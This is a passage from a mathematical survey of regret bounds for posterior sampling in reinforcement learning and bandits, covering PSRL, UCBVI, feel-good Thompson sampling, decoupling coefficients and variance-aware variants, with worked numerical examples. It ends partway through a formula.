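Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* that the constant $L$ can hide a strong dependence on $H$. They study dynamics drawn from a Gaussian process, a prior over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Proofs that use the confidence sets of optimistic algorithms give regret bounds at least linear in the information gain here. Flynn and colleagues instead use chaining, which controls errors over a sequence of increasingly fine grids, and prove a bound of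 order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{\gamma T}$, where $\gamma$ is the expected information gain. This bound grows only with the square root of $\gamma$, so even the best available confidence sets do not always give the best analysis of posterior sampling. They also show that the visited states stay within a ball of slowly growing radius, which earlier proofs had assumed or ignored.

### The case against separate confidence intervals

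PSRL and optimistic algorithms can have similar regret bounds but perform differently. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) shows that if the standard proof gives a regret bound for an optimistic algorithm that acts on the best model in a confidence set, then PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most twice that bound plus 2. The paper also argues that practical optimistic algorithms do worse than PSRL because they combine separate confidence intervals.

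Their example involves only estimation. A single action leads from the start to one of 100 equally likely states. Half the states give reward 1 and half give 0, so the value is 0.5. After 1,000 episodes the learner has visited each state about ten times. If it assumes reward noise with variance 1, each estimated reward has a standard error of about 0.32. These errors are independent and mostly cancel in the average, so the estimated value has a standard error of only 0.032. An optimistic model that raises every reward by one standard error raises the value by 0.32, ten times as much as the uncertainty in the value warrants.

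Unknown transitions cause a similar problem. Suppose the learner knows the rewards but must estimate the 100 probabilities from the same 1,000 episodes. The absolute errors in these estimates typically add up to about 0.25. A confidence set that limits only this total also contains a model in which all the errors shift probability towards the rewarding states, and that model's value is about 0.13 too high. The true error in the estimated value is about 0.016.

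Separate confidence intervals form a box, while the plausible combinations of errors fill an ellipsoid inside it. An optimistic algorithm picks a corner of the box, which can be $\sqrt{S}$ times too far out. It can also overestimate across time steps. If the errors at $H$ steps are independent, their sum grows like $\sqrt{H}$, but if the algorithm raises its estimate at every step, the total overestimate grows like $H$. PSRL draws a single model, in which errors in different directions can cancel.

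Osband and Van Roy improve PSRL's Bayesian regret bound from $S\sqrt{AH^3T}$ to $\sqrt{SAH^3T}$ when the transition probabilities have independent Dirichlet priors and are the same at every step. They conjecture that the true rate is $H\sqrt{SAT}$. They expect a statistically efficient optimistic algorithm exists, but suspect it would be computationally intractable, since optimising over an ellipsoid can be NP-hard even in linear bandits.

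### The reply from UCBVI

Osband also co-wrote *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017), which answered much of this argument. The paper presents UCBVI, an optimistic form of value iteration for tabular problems. In each episode, UCBVI plans backwards with the observed transition frequencies, adding a bonus to every state-action pair, and then acts greedily. Its computation is of the same order as solving a known model.

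Two changes make the bonuses small enough. The first removes a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. The learner needs only the expected next-step value, which is one number, rather than all $S$ components of the next-state distribution, so Azar and colleagues bound the estimation error of the expected optimal value directly. As in LSVI-UCB++, the difference between the optimistic values and $V^\star$ adds only a lower-order term. In the example with unknown transitions, such a bonus would be about 0.016, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

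The second change removes a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ by scaling the bonus with the estimated variance of the next-step value. It works for the same reason as the variance weights in LSVI-UCB++.

For transitions that are the same at every step, the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{SAT} + H^2S^2A + H^{1.5}\sqrt{T},$$

and it matches the lower bound once $T$ exceeds about $H^2S^3A$, provided that $SA \ge H$. The bound holds for every fixed environment, so it is stronger than the Bayesian rate that Osband and Van Roy had conjectured for PSRL.

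UCBVI refutes only part of the argument. It assumes known rewards, and a version with a separate bonus for each unknown reward would still overestimate the value in the first example. The overestimate in episode $t$ is of order $\sqrt{S/t}$, which sums to order $\sqrt{ST}$ over $T$ episodes and is within the minimax rate. Separate bonuses can therefore be much too large in an easy problem and still give the minimax rate.

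The constants are also large. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) tightens the bonuses and the bound. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a failure probability of 0.05, even the improved bound falls below the trivial bound $HT$ only after about $10^{10}$ episodes. A later algorithm, MVP, achieves the optimal rate for every $T$, but its constants are much larger.

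### Why unmodified PSRL is minimax-optimal on average

After UCBVI, it was unclear whether PSRL itself achieved the optimal rate. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved in September 2026 that it does. For tabular problems whose transitions may differ between steps, PSRL has Bayesian regret of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3T} + S^2AH^2$$

under every joint prior, up to logarithmic factors. The prior may correlate rewards and transitions across states, actions and steps in any way. The leading term matches the minimax rate. It is also the best possible bound over all priors, because the random hard instance in the lower-bound proof is itself a prior.

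| Result for PSRL | Problem | Prior | Leading Bayesian regret | Excess over minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Tabular, same transitions at every step | Any | $S\sqrt{AH^3T}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy | Tabular, same transitions at every step | Independent Dirichlet | $\sqrt{SAH^3T}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Goo and Hong | Tabular, transitions vary by step | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^3T}$ | None |
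| Goo and Hong | Linear mixture, transitions vary by step | Any | $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ | None |

The factor-of-two theorem does not extend UCBVI's guarantee to PSRL. The theorem applies only to optimistic algorithms that act on a model from a confidence set, and UCBVI's values, after bonuses and clipping, need not be the optimal values of any single model.

Fix a step and a state-action pair that the learner has visited $n$ times. Let $P$ and $V^\star$ be the true transition distribution and optimal next-step values, $P_t$ and $V_t$ their counterparts in the sampled model, and $\hat{p}$ the observed frequencies of next states. Posterior matching reduces the regret to reward errors, which are easy to bound, and transition errors $(P_t - P)V_t$. For a value function $V$ fixed in advance, the error $(\hat{p} - P)V$ is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)/n}$, whatever the number of states $S$. This bound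 does not directly apply to $V_t$, because $V_t$ comes from the same draw as $P_t$ and that draw depends on the data. A bound that holds for all value functions at once has an extra factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

**The empirical reference.** Goo and Hong insert $\hat{p}$ between the two models and split the error into three terms:

$$(P_t - P)V_t = \underbrace{(P_t - \hat{p})V_t}_{\text{sampled model}} + \underbrace{(\hat{p} - P)V^\star}_{\text{true model}} + \underbrace{(\hat{p} - P)(V_t - V^\star)}_{\text{value mismatch}}.$$

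The sampled-model and true-model terms each pair a model with its own optimal values. If a fixed model is the true one, its value function is a fixed vector, so the average value of the observed next states should be close to the model's prediction. The confidence set contains every model that passes this test on the past data. The true model passes with high probability, and by posterior matching the sampled model passes with the same probability. The proof does not require a bound that holds for all models simultaneously, so neither term has the factor of $\sqrt{S}$. Only the mismatch term, which is of order $\sqrt{S\,\mathrm{Var}(V_t - V^\star)/n}$, has this factor.

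**The variance argument.** It remains to show that the variance of $V_t - V^\star$ is small. Take any functions $v_h$ with values between $-H$ and $H$ and $v_{H+1} = 0$, and let $\rho_h = v_h(s_h) - (Pv_{h+1})(s_h,a_h)$ be the expected drop in value at step $h$. The variances of the next-step values along the learner's path then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(v_2) + \dots + \mathrm{Var}(v_{H+1})\right] \le 2H\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\rho_1| + \dots + |\rho_H|\,\right].$$

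To see this, we write each variance as the mean of $v_{h+1}^2$ minus $(Pv_{h+1})^2$ and shift the index of the squares by one step. The sum then contains differences $v_h^2 - (Pv_{h+1})^2$, each at most $2H|\rho_h|$.

If $v$ is the value function of a single model, the drops $\rho_h$ include the rewards, so the bound is of order $H^2$ per episode even after the learner knows the environment well. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is of order $SAH$, up to a logarithmic factor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors then add up to order $\sqrt{SAH \cdot H^2T} = \sqrt{SAH^3T}$, which is the leading term.

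For $v = V_t - V^\star$, the rewards cancel except for their estimation errors. Each step then leaves only the sampled model's error and the value lost by taking the sampled policy's action. Over an episode, this lost value adds up to the regret. The mismatch variance is therefore at most $2H$ times the sum of the model errors and the regret, so it goes to zero as they do.

Let $x$ be the total model error plus regret over all episodes. Apart from constants and logarithms, the three terms give

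$$x \le a + \sqrt{bx}, \qquad a = \sqrt{SAH^3T}, \qquad b = S^2AH^2.$$

This implies $x \le 2a + b$, so handling all value functions at once increases only $b$, which depends on $T$ only through logarithms. Bounding the variances of $V_t$ and $V^\star$ separately would leave a mismatch of order $S\sqrt{AH^3T}$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, $a$ exceeds $b$ after about 40,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

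In linear mixture problems, the transition error is a difference between two parameter vectors along a direction set by the sampled values. Goo and Hong can therefore bound it with a variance-weighted confidence width, without an empirical reference. For this setting, they assume that rewards are known and deterministic. Both theorems require exact posterior draws and exact planning.

### A fixed environment where sampling fails

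Zhang gives a bandit with two actions in which plain posterior sampling explores far too little. There are $N$ candidates, all equally likely under the prior:

| Candidate | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| $f_j$, for $j = 2, \dots, N$ | 0.5 | $0.4j/N$ | 1 |

The posterior weight of a candidate is its prior weight times $\exp(-\eta \sum_i (f(a_i) - r_i)^2)$ for some $\eta > 0$. In the first round, the learner draws a wrong candidate with probability $1 - 1/N$ and takes action 1. All candidates predict the same reward for that action, so the observation does not change their relative weights. The posterior stays uniform until the learner draws $f_1$, and the learner incurs regret 0.5 in every round before that.

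The learner never draws $f_1$ in $T$ rounds with probability $(1-1/N)^T$, and its regret is then $0.5T$. Its expected regret is therefore at least

$$0.5\,T\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^T.$$

With $N = T = 1000$, this bound is about 184. It ignores runs in which the learner draws $f_1$ late, and counting the rounds before that draw raises it to about 316. If $N$ and $T$ grow together, the regret is linear in $T$, whereas other algorithms have worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for two actions. An optimistic algorithm would follow $f_1$ in the first round because it predicts the highest reward. Perturbing past rewards, as in randomised least squares, does not help, because the candidates agree on everything the learner has seen.

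This does not contradict the Bayesian guarantee, which averages over environments drawn from the same uniform prior. The environment above has probability $1/N$. In each of the other $N-1$ environments, action 1 is best, so the learner is right to prefer it. Suppose rewards have no noise, so one pull of action 2 identifies the truth. With $N = T = 1000$, the bad environment then adds $316/1000$, or about 0.32, to the Bayesian regret. The other environments together add about 0.19, from rounds where the learner draws $f_1$ by mistake. The total is about 0.5 over a thousand rounds. Goo and Hong's theorem covers joint priors such as Zhang's, and it holds easily here.

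Russo and Van Roy generalise the first section's conversion from Bayesian to worst-case regret. If environments follow one distribution and the learner assumes another, the regret grows by at most the largest ratio of an environment's true probability to its assumed probability. This ratio is $N = 1000$ when the environment is certainly $f_1$. The learner could also choose a less neutral prior. With a prior weight of 1/2 on $f_1$, the expected regret without noise would be about 0.5 even when $f_1$ is true. In a large class, however, nobody knows in advance which candidates need the extra weight.

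The three-candidate example of the first section does not have this trap. The candidates are $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ and the true $C = (0.4, 0.6)$, and only a draw of $A$ causes regret. Relative to $C$, each pull of action 1 adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the squared loss of $A$ on average, and each pull of action 2 adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the weight of $A$ falls whichever action the learner takes. With $\eta = 2$ and a uniform prior, and ignoring noise, the expected regret over all rounds is below 0.4. Candidate $B$ loses weight only under action 2, but the learner takes that action whenever it draws $B$, and action 2 is optimal.

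Posterior sampling fails in Zhang's example because the action that is optimal under the wrong candidates cannot distinguish them from the truth. Belomestny and colleagues describe variants of PSRL that add optimism to the sampling and achieve tight worst-case bounds in tabular problems. For general classes, Zhang still uses a single draw but adds the feel-good term, which favours $f_1$ because $f_1$ predicts the highest optimal value.

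## Feel-good Thompson sampling in contextual bandits

In Zhang's two-action example, plain posterior sampling keeps choosing the worse action because the rewards it observes are never evidence against the candidate reward functions under which that action is best. Zhang therefore gives each candidate extra weight that increases with the highest reward it predicts for any action.

In round $t$ of a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context $x_t$, draws a candidate reward function $f_t$, takes the action $a_t$ that $f_t$ ranks highest, and receives a reward $r_t$. Write $f(x)$ for $\max_a f(x,a)$, the best reward that a candidate promises in context $x$. With a prior $p_0$, the feel-good posterior is

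$$p_t(f) \;\propto\; p_0(f)\, \exp\left(-\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \left(f(x_s,a_s) - r_s\right)^2\right) \exp\left(\lambda \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} f(x_s)\right).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how heavily a poor fit counts against a candidate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the feel-good term. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain Thompson sampling. Zhang also caps the predicted reward in this term, so that a candidate cannot gain unlimited weight by predicting extremely high rewards.

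### Cumulative and current-step bonuses

Zhang's cumulative feel-good term sums the largest reward that $f$ predicts in each past context. For reinforcement learning, Dann and colleagues use only the prediction for the current step. In a bandit, this current-step form replaces the last factor with $\exp(\lambda f(x_t))$. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Li and Gu, 2025) distinguishes the two forms and shows that the current-step form also works for contextual bandits.

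The two forms need very different values of $\lambda$. A cumulative bonus grows every round, like the evidence, so $\lambda$ must be small or the bonus will outweigh the evidence. Suppose $\eta = 0.25$ and the candidates are the three from the first section, $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, $B = (0.4, 0.8)$ and the true $C = (0.4, 0.6)$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, each pull of action 2 raises the log weight of $A$ relative to $B$ by 0.02 on average, and each pull of action 1 lowers it by 0.0125. The learner then takes action 1 in about 62% of rounds however long it runs, and its regret grows linearly. If $\lambda = 0.1$, $A$ loses weight to $B$ whichever action the learner takes, and the learner gradually stops taking action 1.

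A current-step bonus has a fixed size, so it must be large from the start. In the theory, $\lambda$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the cumulative form and order $\sqrt{T}$ in the current-step form. By the last round, the total weight on predicted rewards is of order $\sqrt{T}$ in both forms.

### The two examples again

In Zhang's example, the true candidate $f_1$ promises a reward of 1 and the other $N-1$ candidates promise 0.5. As long as the learner takes only action 1, the feel-good term alone changes their relative weights. Let $N = 1000$. With a cumulative bonus, the odds of drawing $f_1$ after $n$ pulls of action 1 are

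$$\frac{e^{0.5\lambda n}}{999}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds become even after $\ln(999)/0.05 \approx 138$ rounds. The learner will probably draw $f_1$ sooner, because the chance rises steadily. It has about an even chance of doing so within 72 rounds, compared with 693 for plain posterior sampling. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$, the odds become even after about 437 rounds. Zhang suggests that starting with a large weight and decaying it would reduce the regret in this example to a constant, but does not analyse that version.

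With a current-step bonus of weight $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, the odds in favour of $f_1$ are $e^{15.8}/999$, or about 7,370 to 1, in the first round. With a weight of 5, the odds would stay at about 1 to 82 until the learner drew $f_1$.

The bonus is harmful when the candidate that predicts the highest reward is wrong. In the three-candidate example, with a current-step weight of 5 and a uniform prior, the first-round weights of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are proportional to $e^{4.5}$, $e^{4}$ and $e^{3}$. The probability of drawing $A$ rises from 33% to about 55%, and the round's expected regret rises from 0.067 to 0.109. With $\eta = 0.5$, it takes about 12 pulls of action 1 to cancel the advantage that the bonus gives $A$ over $C$. If $A$ were the true function, the same bonus would reduce the first-round regret from 0.47 to 0.32.

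### Decoupling a candidate from its action

With one step per episode, the regret formula of the first section becomes

$$f^\star(x_t) - f^\star(x_t,a_t) = \underbrace{f_t(x_t,a_t) - f^\star(x_t,a_t)}_{\text{prediction error}} - \underbrace{\left(f_t(x_t) - f^\star(x_t)\right)}_{\text{feel-good error}}.$$

In Zhang's example, every candidate correctly predicts the reward of the action it rates highest, so the prediction error is always zero. All the regret comes from the feel-good error, because the wrong candidates predict a maximum reward of 0.5 when a reward of 1 is available.

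The prediction error is difficult to bound because $a_t$ depends on $f_t$. A candidate tends to choose an action that it overrates, so its error there can be much larger than its error on an action chosen independently. The single-round decoupling coefficient measures how much larger. It is the smallest $K$ such that, for every context $x$, every distribution $q$ over candidates and every $\mu > 0$,

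$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim q}\left[f(x,a_f) - f^\star(x,a_f)\right] \;\le\; \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{f \sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{g \sim q}\left[\left(f(x,a_g) - f^\star(x,a_g)\right)^2\right] + \frac{K}{4\mu},$$

where $a_f$ is the action that $f$ ranks highest in context $x$. On the left, each candidate chooses the action on which we test it. On the right, an independently drawn candidate $g$ chooses the action. (The online decoupling coefficient instead compares a candidate's new error with its errors on earlier data.)

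For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, $K$ is at most $d$. Write a candidate's error as $v_f^\top \phi(x,a)$, where $v_f$ is the difference between its weights and the true ones, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_g[\phi(x,a_g)\phi(x,a_g)^\top]$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_f\left[v_f^\top \phi(x,a_f)\right] = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\left(\Sigma^{1/2} v_f\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\phi(x,a_f)\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_f\left[v_f^\top \Sigma\, v_f\right]}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_f\left[\phi(x,a_f)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x,a_f)\right]}.$$

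The expectation under the first root is the mean squared error with independent draws. The expectation under the second root is the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is $d$. Since $\sqrt{dE} \le \mu E + d/(4\mu)$ for any $E \ge 0$, the coefficient is at most $d$. (If $\Sigma$ is singular, its pseudoinverse gives the same bound.)

The weights can be arbitrary nonlinear functions of the context and the candidate's parameters, because the proof fixes the context and needs linearity only across actions. With $A$ actions and no other structure, each action can have its own feature, so $K \le A$. In the three-candidate example under a uniform $q$, the average prediction error is 0.233 and the mean squared error with independent draws is 0.072, so $K$ only has to be at least $0.233^2/0.072 \approx 0.75$, well below the general bound of 2 for two actions.

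### The regret proof

The rest of Zhang's proof uses online aggregation, a technique for analysing averages of many predictors. It compares each candidate with the truth through the relative loss

$$\ell_t(f) = \eta\left[\left(f(x_t,a_t)-r_t\right)^2 - \left(f^\star(x_t,a_t)-r_t\right)^2\right] - \lambda\left[f(x_t) - f^\star(x_t)\right]$$

and tracks the average weight of the class relative to $f^\star$,

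$$W_t = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p_0}\left[\exp\left(-\sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_s(f)\right)\right].$$

This average starts at $W_0 = 1$. For a uniform prior over $N$ candidates, it never falls below $1/N$, since $f^\star$ has prior weight $1/N$ and relative loss zero.

The ratio $W_t/W_{t-1}$ equals the average of $\exp(-\ell_t(f))$ over the posterior $p_t$. Let $\tilde f$ be a fresh draw from $p_t$, independent of $a_t$. For rewards in $[0,1]$ and $\eta \le 1/4$, Zhang shows that

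$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\right] \le -\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tilde f(x_t,a_t) - f^\star(x_t,a_t)\right)^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_t(x_t) - f^\star(x_t)\right] + 6\lambda^2.$$

So $W_t$ tends to shrink whenever models drawn from the posterior predict rewards poorly or their highest predicted reward is too low. This cannot happen too often, because $\log W_t$ can fall by at most $\log N$ in total.

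Dividing by $\lambda$ turns this into an upper bound on a multiple of the squared error minus the feel-good error. The decoupling inequality with $\mu = \eta/(4\lambda)$ bounds the prediction error by the same multiple of the squared error, plus $\lambda K/\eta$. Adding the two and summing over rounds makes the logarithms telescope:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)] \le \frac{\lambda K T}{\eta} + 6\lambda T + \frac{\log N}{\lambda}.$$

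With $\eta = 1/4$ and the best $\lambda$, the regret is at most $4\sqrt{(K+2)\,T\log N}$. This bound holds for every fixed $f^\star$ in the class, even if an adversary picks each context after seeing the history. For two actions and 1,000 candidates, the bound is about 21,000 after a million rounds. In Zhang's example, it falls below the largest possible regret of $0.5T$ only after about 1,770 rounds.

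The feel-good error averages to zero only in a Bayesian analysis, so this worst-case proof requires the feel-good term to offset it. The proof also requires a flatter posterior than the exact Bayesian one. For Gaussian noise with variance 1/4, the exact posterior has $\eta = 2$, so $\eta = 1/4$ gives each observation one-eighth of its Bayesian weight.

For the current-step form, the corresponding argument gives one inequality per round. If the noise is at most of the size Zhang assumes and $\eta \le 1$, then

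$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(f_t(x_s,a_s)-f^\star(x_s,a_s)\right)^2 - \lambda\left(f_t(x_t)-f^\star(x_t)\right)\right] \le \log N.$$

The left-hand side tests $f_t$ on all earlier data, so the proof needs the online decoupling coefficient $K_{\text{on}}$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and summing over rounds gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)] \le \frac{\lambda K_{\text{on}}}{2\eta} + \frac{T\log N}{\lambda}.$$

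$T$ multiplies $1/\lambda$ in this bound and $\lambda$ in the cumulative bound, so the best weight $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt{T\log N/K_{\text{on}}}$ for this bound and $\sqrt{\log N/(KT)}$ for the cumulative one.

### The rate in linear bandits

A linear class contains infinitely many functions, so the bound uses the negative logarithm of the prior mass near $f^\star$ in place of $\log N$. If the weights lie in a unit ball and the prior is uniform there, the functions within $1/T$ of $f^\star$ have prior mass at least $(2T)^{-d}$, so this term is at most $d\log(2T)$. With $K \le d$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the rate of confidence-bound methods and the lower bound for linear bandits.

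Earlier worst-case analyses of linear Thompson sampling inflated the noise until draws were optimistic often enough, which limited their regret bounds to $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$. In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) describe this inflation as tempering, or raising the likelihood to a power $\alpha < 1$. For a Gaussian posterior dominated by data, $\alpha = 1/d$ multiplies the standard deviation by about $\sqrt{d}$. For this choice of $\alpha$, they prove an expected regret bound of order $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$ without assuming a Gaussian posterior. They also prove a matching lower bound when $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/d$, so a better proof cannot remove the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ at that level of tempering. The lower bound does not apply to Zhang's posterior, which adds a preference for high rewards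 and whose $\eta$ does not shrink with $d$.

*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that without the inflation, the method can have linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in $d$. In its examples, after some initial rounds, the learner can choose a zero action, which reveals nothing, or a better action whose value it underestimates because of many small biases pointing in the same direction. A posterior draw rarely offsets all of them at once, so the learner keeps taking the zero action. The biases arise when the learner assumes the wrong prior or noise variance, and can arise even if the rewards have no noise.

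Like Zhang's example, these failures depend on an action that yields regret but no information. Jaiswal and colleagues' regularity conditions exclude Zhang's example, and *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* excludes such actions by assuming a smooth, strongly convex action set. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Worst-case regret | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
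| Confidence bounds | $d\sqrt{T}$ | General action sets |
| Thompson sampling with inflated noise | $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$ | General action sets |
| Thompson sampling without inflation | $d\sqrt{T}$ | Smooth, strongly convex action sets |
| Thompson sampling without inflation | Linear for exponentially many rounds | Hamidi and Bayati's constructions |
| Feel-good Thompson sampling | $d\sqrt{T}$ | General action sets |

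The improvement makes sampling harder. With the maximum over actions in the feel-good term, the posterior for a linear model is generally no longer Gaussian, so the learner needs an approximate sampler. Kitamura and colleagues argue that this removes much of Thompson sampling's practical appeal. Zhang notes in the original paper that the difference may be small for complex models, where even plain Thompson sampling needs an approximate sampler.

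Zhang's analysis also does not recover the best bounds for linear problems with only $A$ actions per round, which are of order $\sqrt{dT\log A}$, up to logarithms in $T$. With $d = 100$ features, $A = 10$ actions and $\log N$ of order $d$, his general bound for finite action sets is better than $d\sqrt{T}$ but still larger than the best bounds by a factor of about $\sqrt{A/\log A} \approx 2$.

### From expected regret to high probability

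A bound on expected regret allows occasional runs with much larger regret. Markov's inequality controls them only weakly: if the expected regret is at most $R$, the regret exceeds $R/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. In October 2026, Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, replaced the factor $1/\delta$ with an added logarithm. For both forms of the bonus in linear bandits, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

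$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le O\left(d\sqrt{T}\log(2T) + \sqrt{T}\log(1/\delta)\right).$$

For the cumulative form with $d = 10$, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the explicit bound is about 194,000, of which only about 17,000 comes from the confidence requirement. Mean rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, so the largest possible regret is two million. Applying Markov's inequality to an expected regret of 177,000 would give a bound of 17.7 million, which is useless because it exceeds that maximum.

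Optimistic algorithms get high-probability bounds from a confidence set that contains the true reward function. This argument does not extend to feel-good Thompson sampling, because a valid confidence set does not guarantee that a posterior draw lies inside it or is optimistic. Earlier proofs for linear Thompson sampling relied on the known shape of a Gaussian, which the feel-good posterior lacks. Its normalising constant is also random.

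Li and colleagues use the fact that if $\mathbb{E}[e^U] \le 1$, then $U$ exceeds $\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. This lets them avoid describing the posterior in their proofs. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed some of the proof ideas under their guidance.

**Cumulative bonus.** Let $b_t$ be the expected value, given the past, of $\mu$ times the squared error minus the feel-good error for a fresh posterior draw. Decoupling, together with a standard concentration bound, shows that

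$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \frac{KT}{4\mu} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t + \sqrt{32\,T\log(1/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The sum of the $b_t$ is still random, because the posterior depends on past rewards. Zhang's proof controls only the average of $\log W_t$, which is too coarse for individual runs. Li and colleagues work with $W_t$ itself and show that, given the past, its expected value changes by a factor of at most $e^{-\lambda b_t + 4\lambda^2}$ in each round. Multiplying these factors gives

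$$\mathbb{E}\left[W_T \exp\left(\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t - 4\lambda^2 T\right)\right] \le 1.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of the $b_t$ is therefore at most $(\log(1/W_T) + \log(1/\delta))/\lambda + 4\lambda T$. For a finite class with a uniform prior, $\log(1/W_T)$ is at most $\log N$.

**Current-step bonus.** The online decoupling inequality holds for every sequence of candidates and actions, so this proof needs no averaging at that step. The difficulty is that $f_t$ depends on the past noise, which appears in both its weight and the normalising constant. Li and colleagues bound the constant from below using only candidates close to $f^\star$, then combine the noise from the constant with the noise from the weight of $f_t$ before taking an expectation. Applying Markov's inequality in each round with failure probability $\delta/T$ gives a bound that holds in every round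 simultaneously, with $\log(T/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$.

Both theorems cover general realizable classes, where the relevant decoupling coefficient and the prior mass near $f^\star$ replace the two factors of $d$. The theorems apply only to bandits, and Li and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and variance-dependent bounds to future work. The feel-good guarantees for reinforcement learning therefore still hold only in expectation.

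### Noise that varies between rounds

If rewards had no noise, a linear bandit learner could achieve regret of order $d$, however large $T$ is. A rate of $d\sqrt{T}$ is therefore wasteful when many rounds have little noise. Li and Gu adapt the current-step posterior to a noise level $\sigma_t$ that the learner knows at the start of each round. Their algorithm, FGTS-VA, samples from

$$p_t(f) \propto p_0(f)\exp\left(-\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\frac{\left(f(x_s,a_s)-r_s\right)^2}{\sigma_s^2} + \lambda_t f(x_t)\right), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{c}{\sigma_t^2}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sigma_s^2}.$$

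To keep the weights finite, the algorithm treats any noise level below $1/\sqrt{T}$ as $1/\sqrt{T}$. An observation with $\sigma_s = 0.1$ counts 100 times as much as one with $\sigma_s = 1$. The bonus is also larger in low-noise rounds, when trying an uncertain action gives a more informative reward.

Write $\Lambda$ for the sum of the $\sigma_t^2$ over all rounds. The expected regret is of order

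$$\sqrt{(1+\Lambda)\,K\log N} + K,$$

where $K$ is now a variance-weighted version of the online decoupling coefficient. In linear bandits this becomes $d\sqrt{\Lambda} + d$, up to logarithms. If one round in ten has $\sigma_t = 1$ and the others have no noise, the leading term is about 3.2 times smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$. If the noise level is always 1, $\lambda_t$ grows like $\sqrt{t}$, so choosing the bonus does not require knowing $T$ in advance.

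Existing proofs for the cumulative form cannot give such a rate. They approximate the average of $\exp(-\eta_t e^2)$, for a prediction error $e$, by a linear function of $e^2$, which works only while $\eta_t e^2$ stays bounded. Since errors can be of constant size, $\eta_t$ must stay below a constant even in rounds where $1/\sigma_t^2$ is very large, so the regret bound keeps a term proportional to $T$. The current-step proof first averages over the reward noise for a fixed candidate, then uses a variational formula to move from fixed candidates to posterior draws. This formula adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior. The definition of the posterior gives the same divergence with the opposite sign, so the two cancel and $\eta_t$ can be as large as $1/\sigma_t^2$.

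FGTS-VA improves on LinVDTS, an earlier variance-aware form of Thompson sampling with regret of order $d^{1.5}\sqrt{\Lambda} + d^{1.5}$. But unlike FGTS-VA, LinVDTS does not need to know the noise levels. Neither does SAVE, a confidence-bound algorithm for linear bandits that already achieves regret of order $d\sqrt{\Lambda} + d$.

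## Feel-good posterior sampling over value functions in reinforcement learning

In a bandit, all candidates are compared with the same observed rewards, so their squared errors contain the same noise. In longer episodes, each candidate value function also supplies the next-step values in its own target, so the noise differs between candidates. GOLF corrects for this by subtracting the loss of the best fit to the same target. Dann and colleagues use a smooth version of this subtraction in a posterior, which extends feel-good Thompson sampling to episodes of any length.

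### Conditional posterior sampling

Let $L_h(f_h, f_{h+1})$ be the squared temporal-difference loss that GOLF uses, and let $p_h$ be a prior over the functions for step $h$. Before each episode, the learner draws a candidate from

$$p_t(f) \propto e^{\lambda f_1(s_1)} \prod_{h=1}^{H} q_h(f_h \mid f_{h+1}), \qquad q_h(f_h \mid f_{h+1}) = \frac{p_h(f_h)\, e^{-\eta L_h(f_h, f_{h+1})}}{\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_h}\left[e^{-\eta L_h(g, f_{h+1})}\right]},$$

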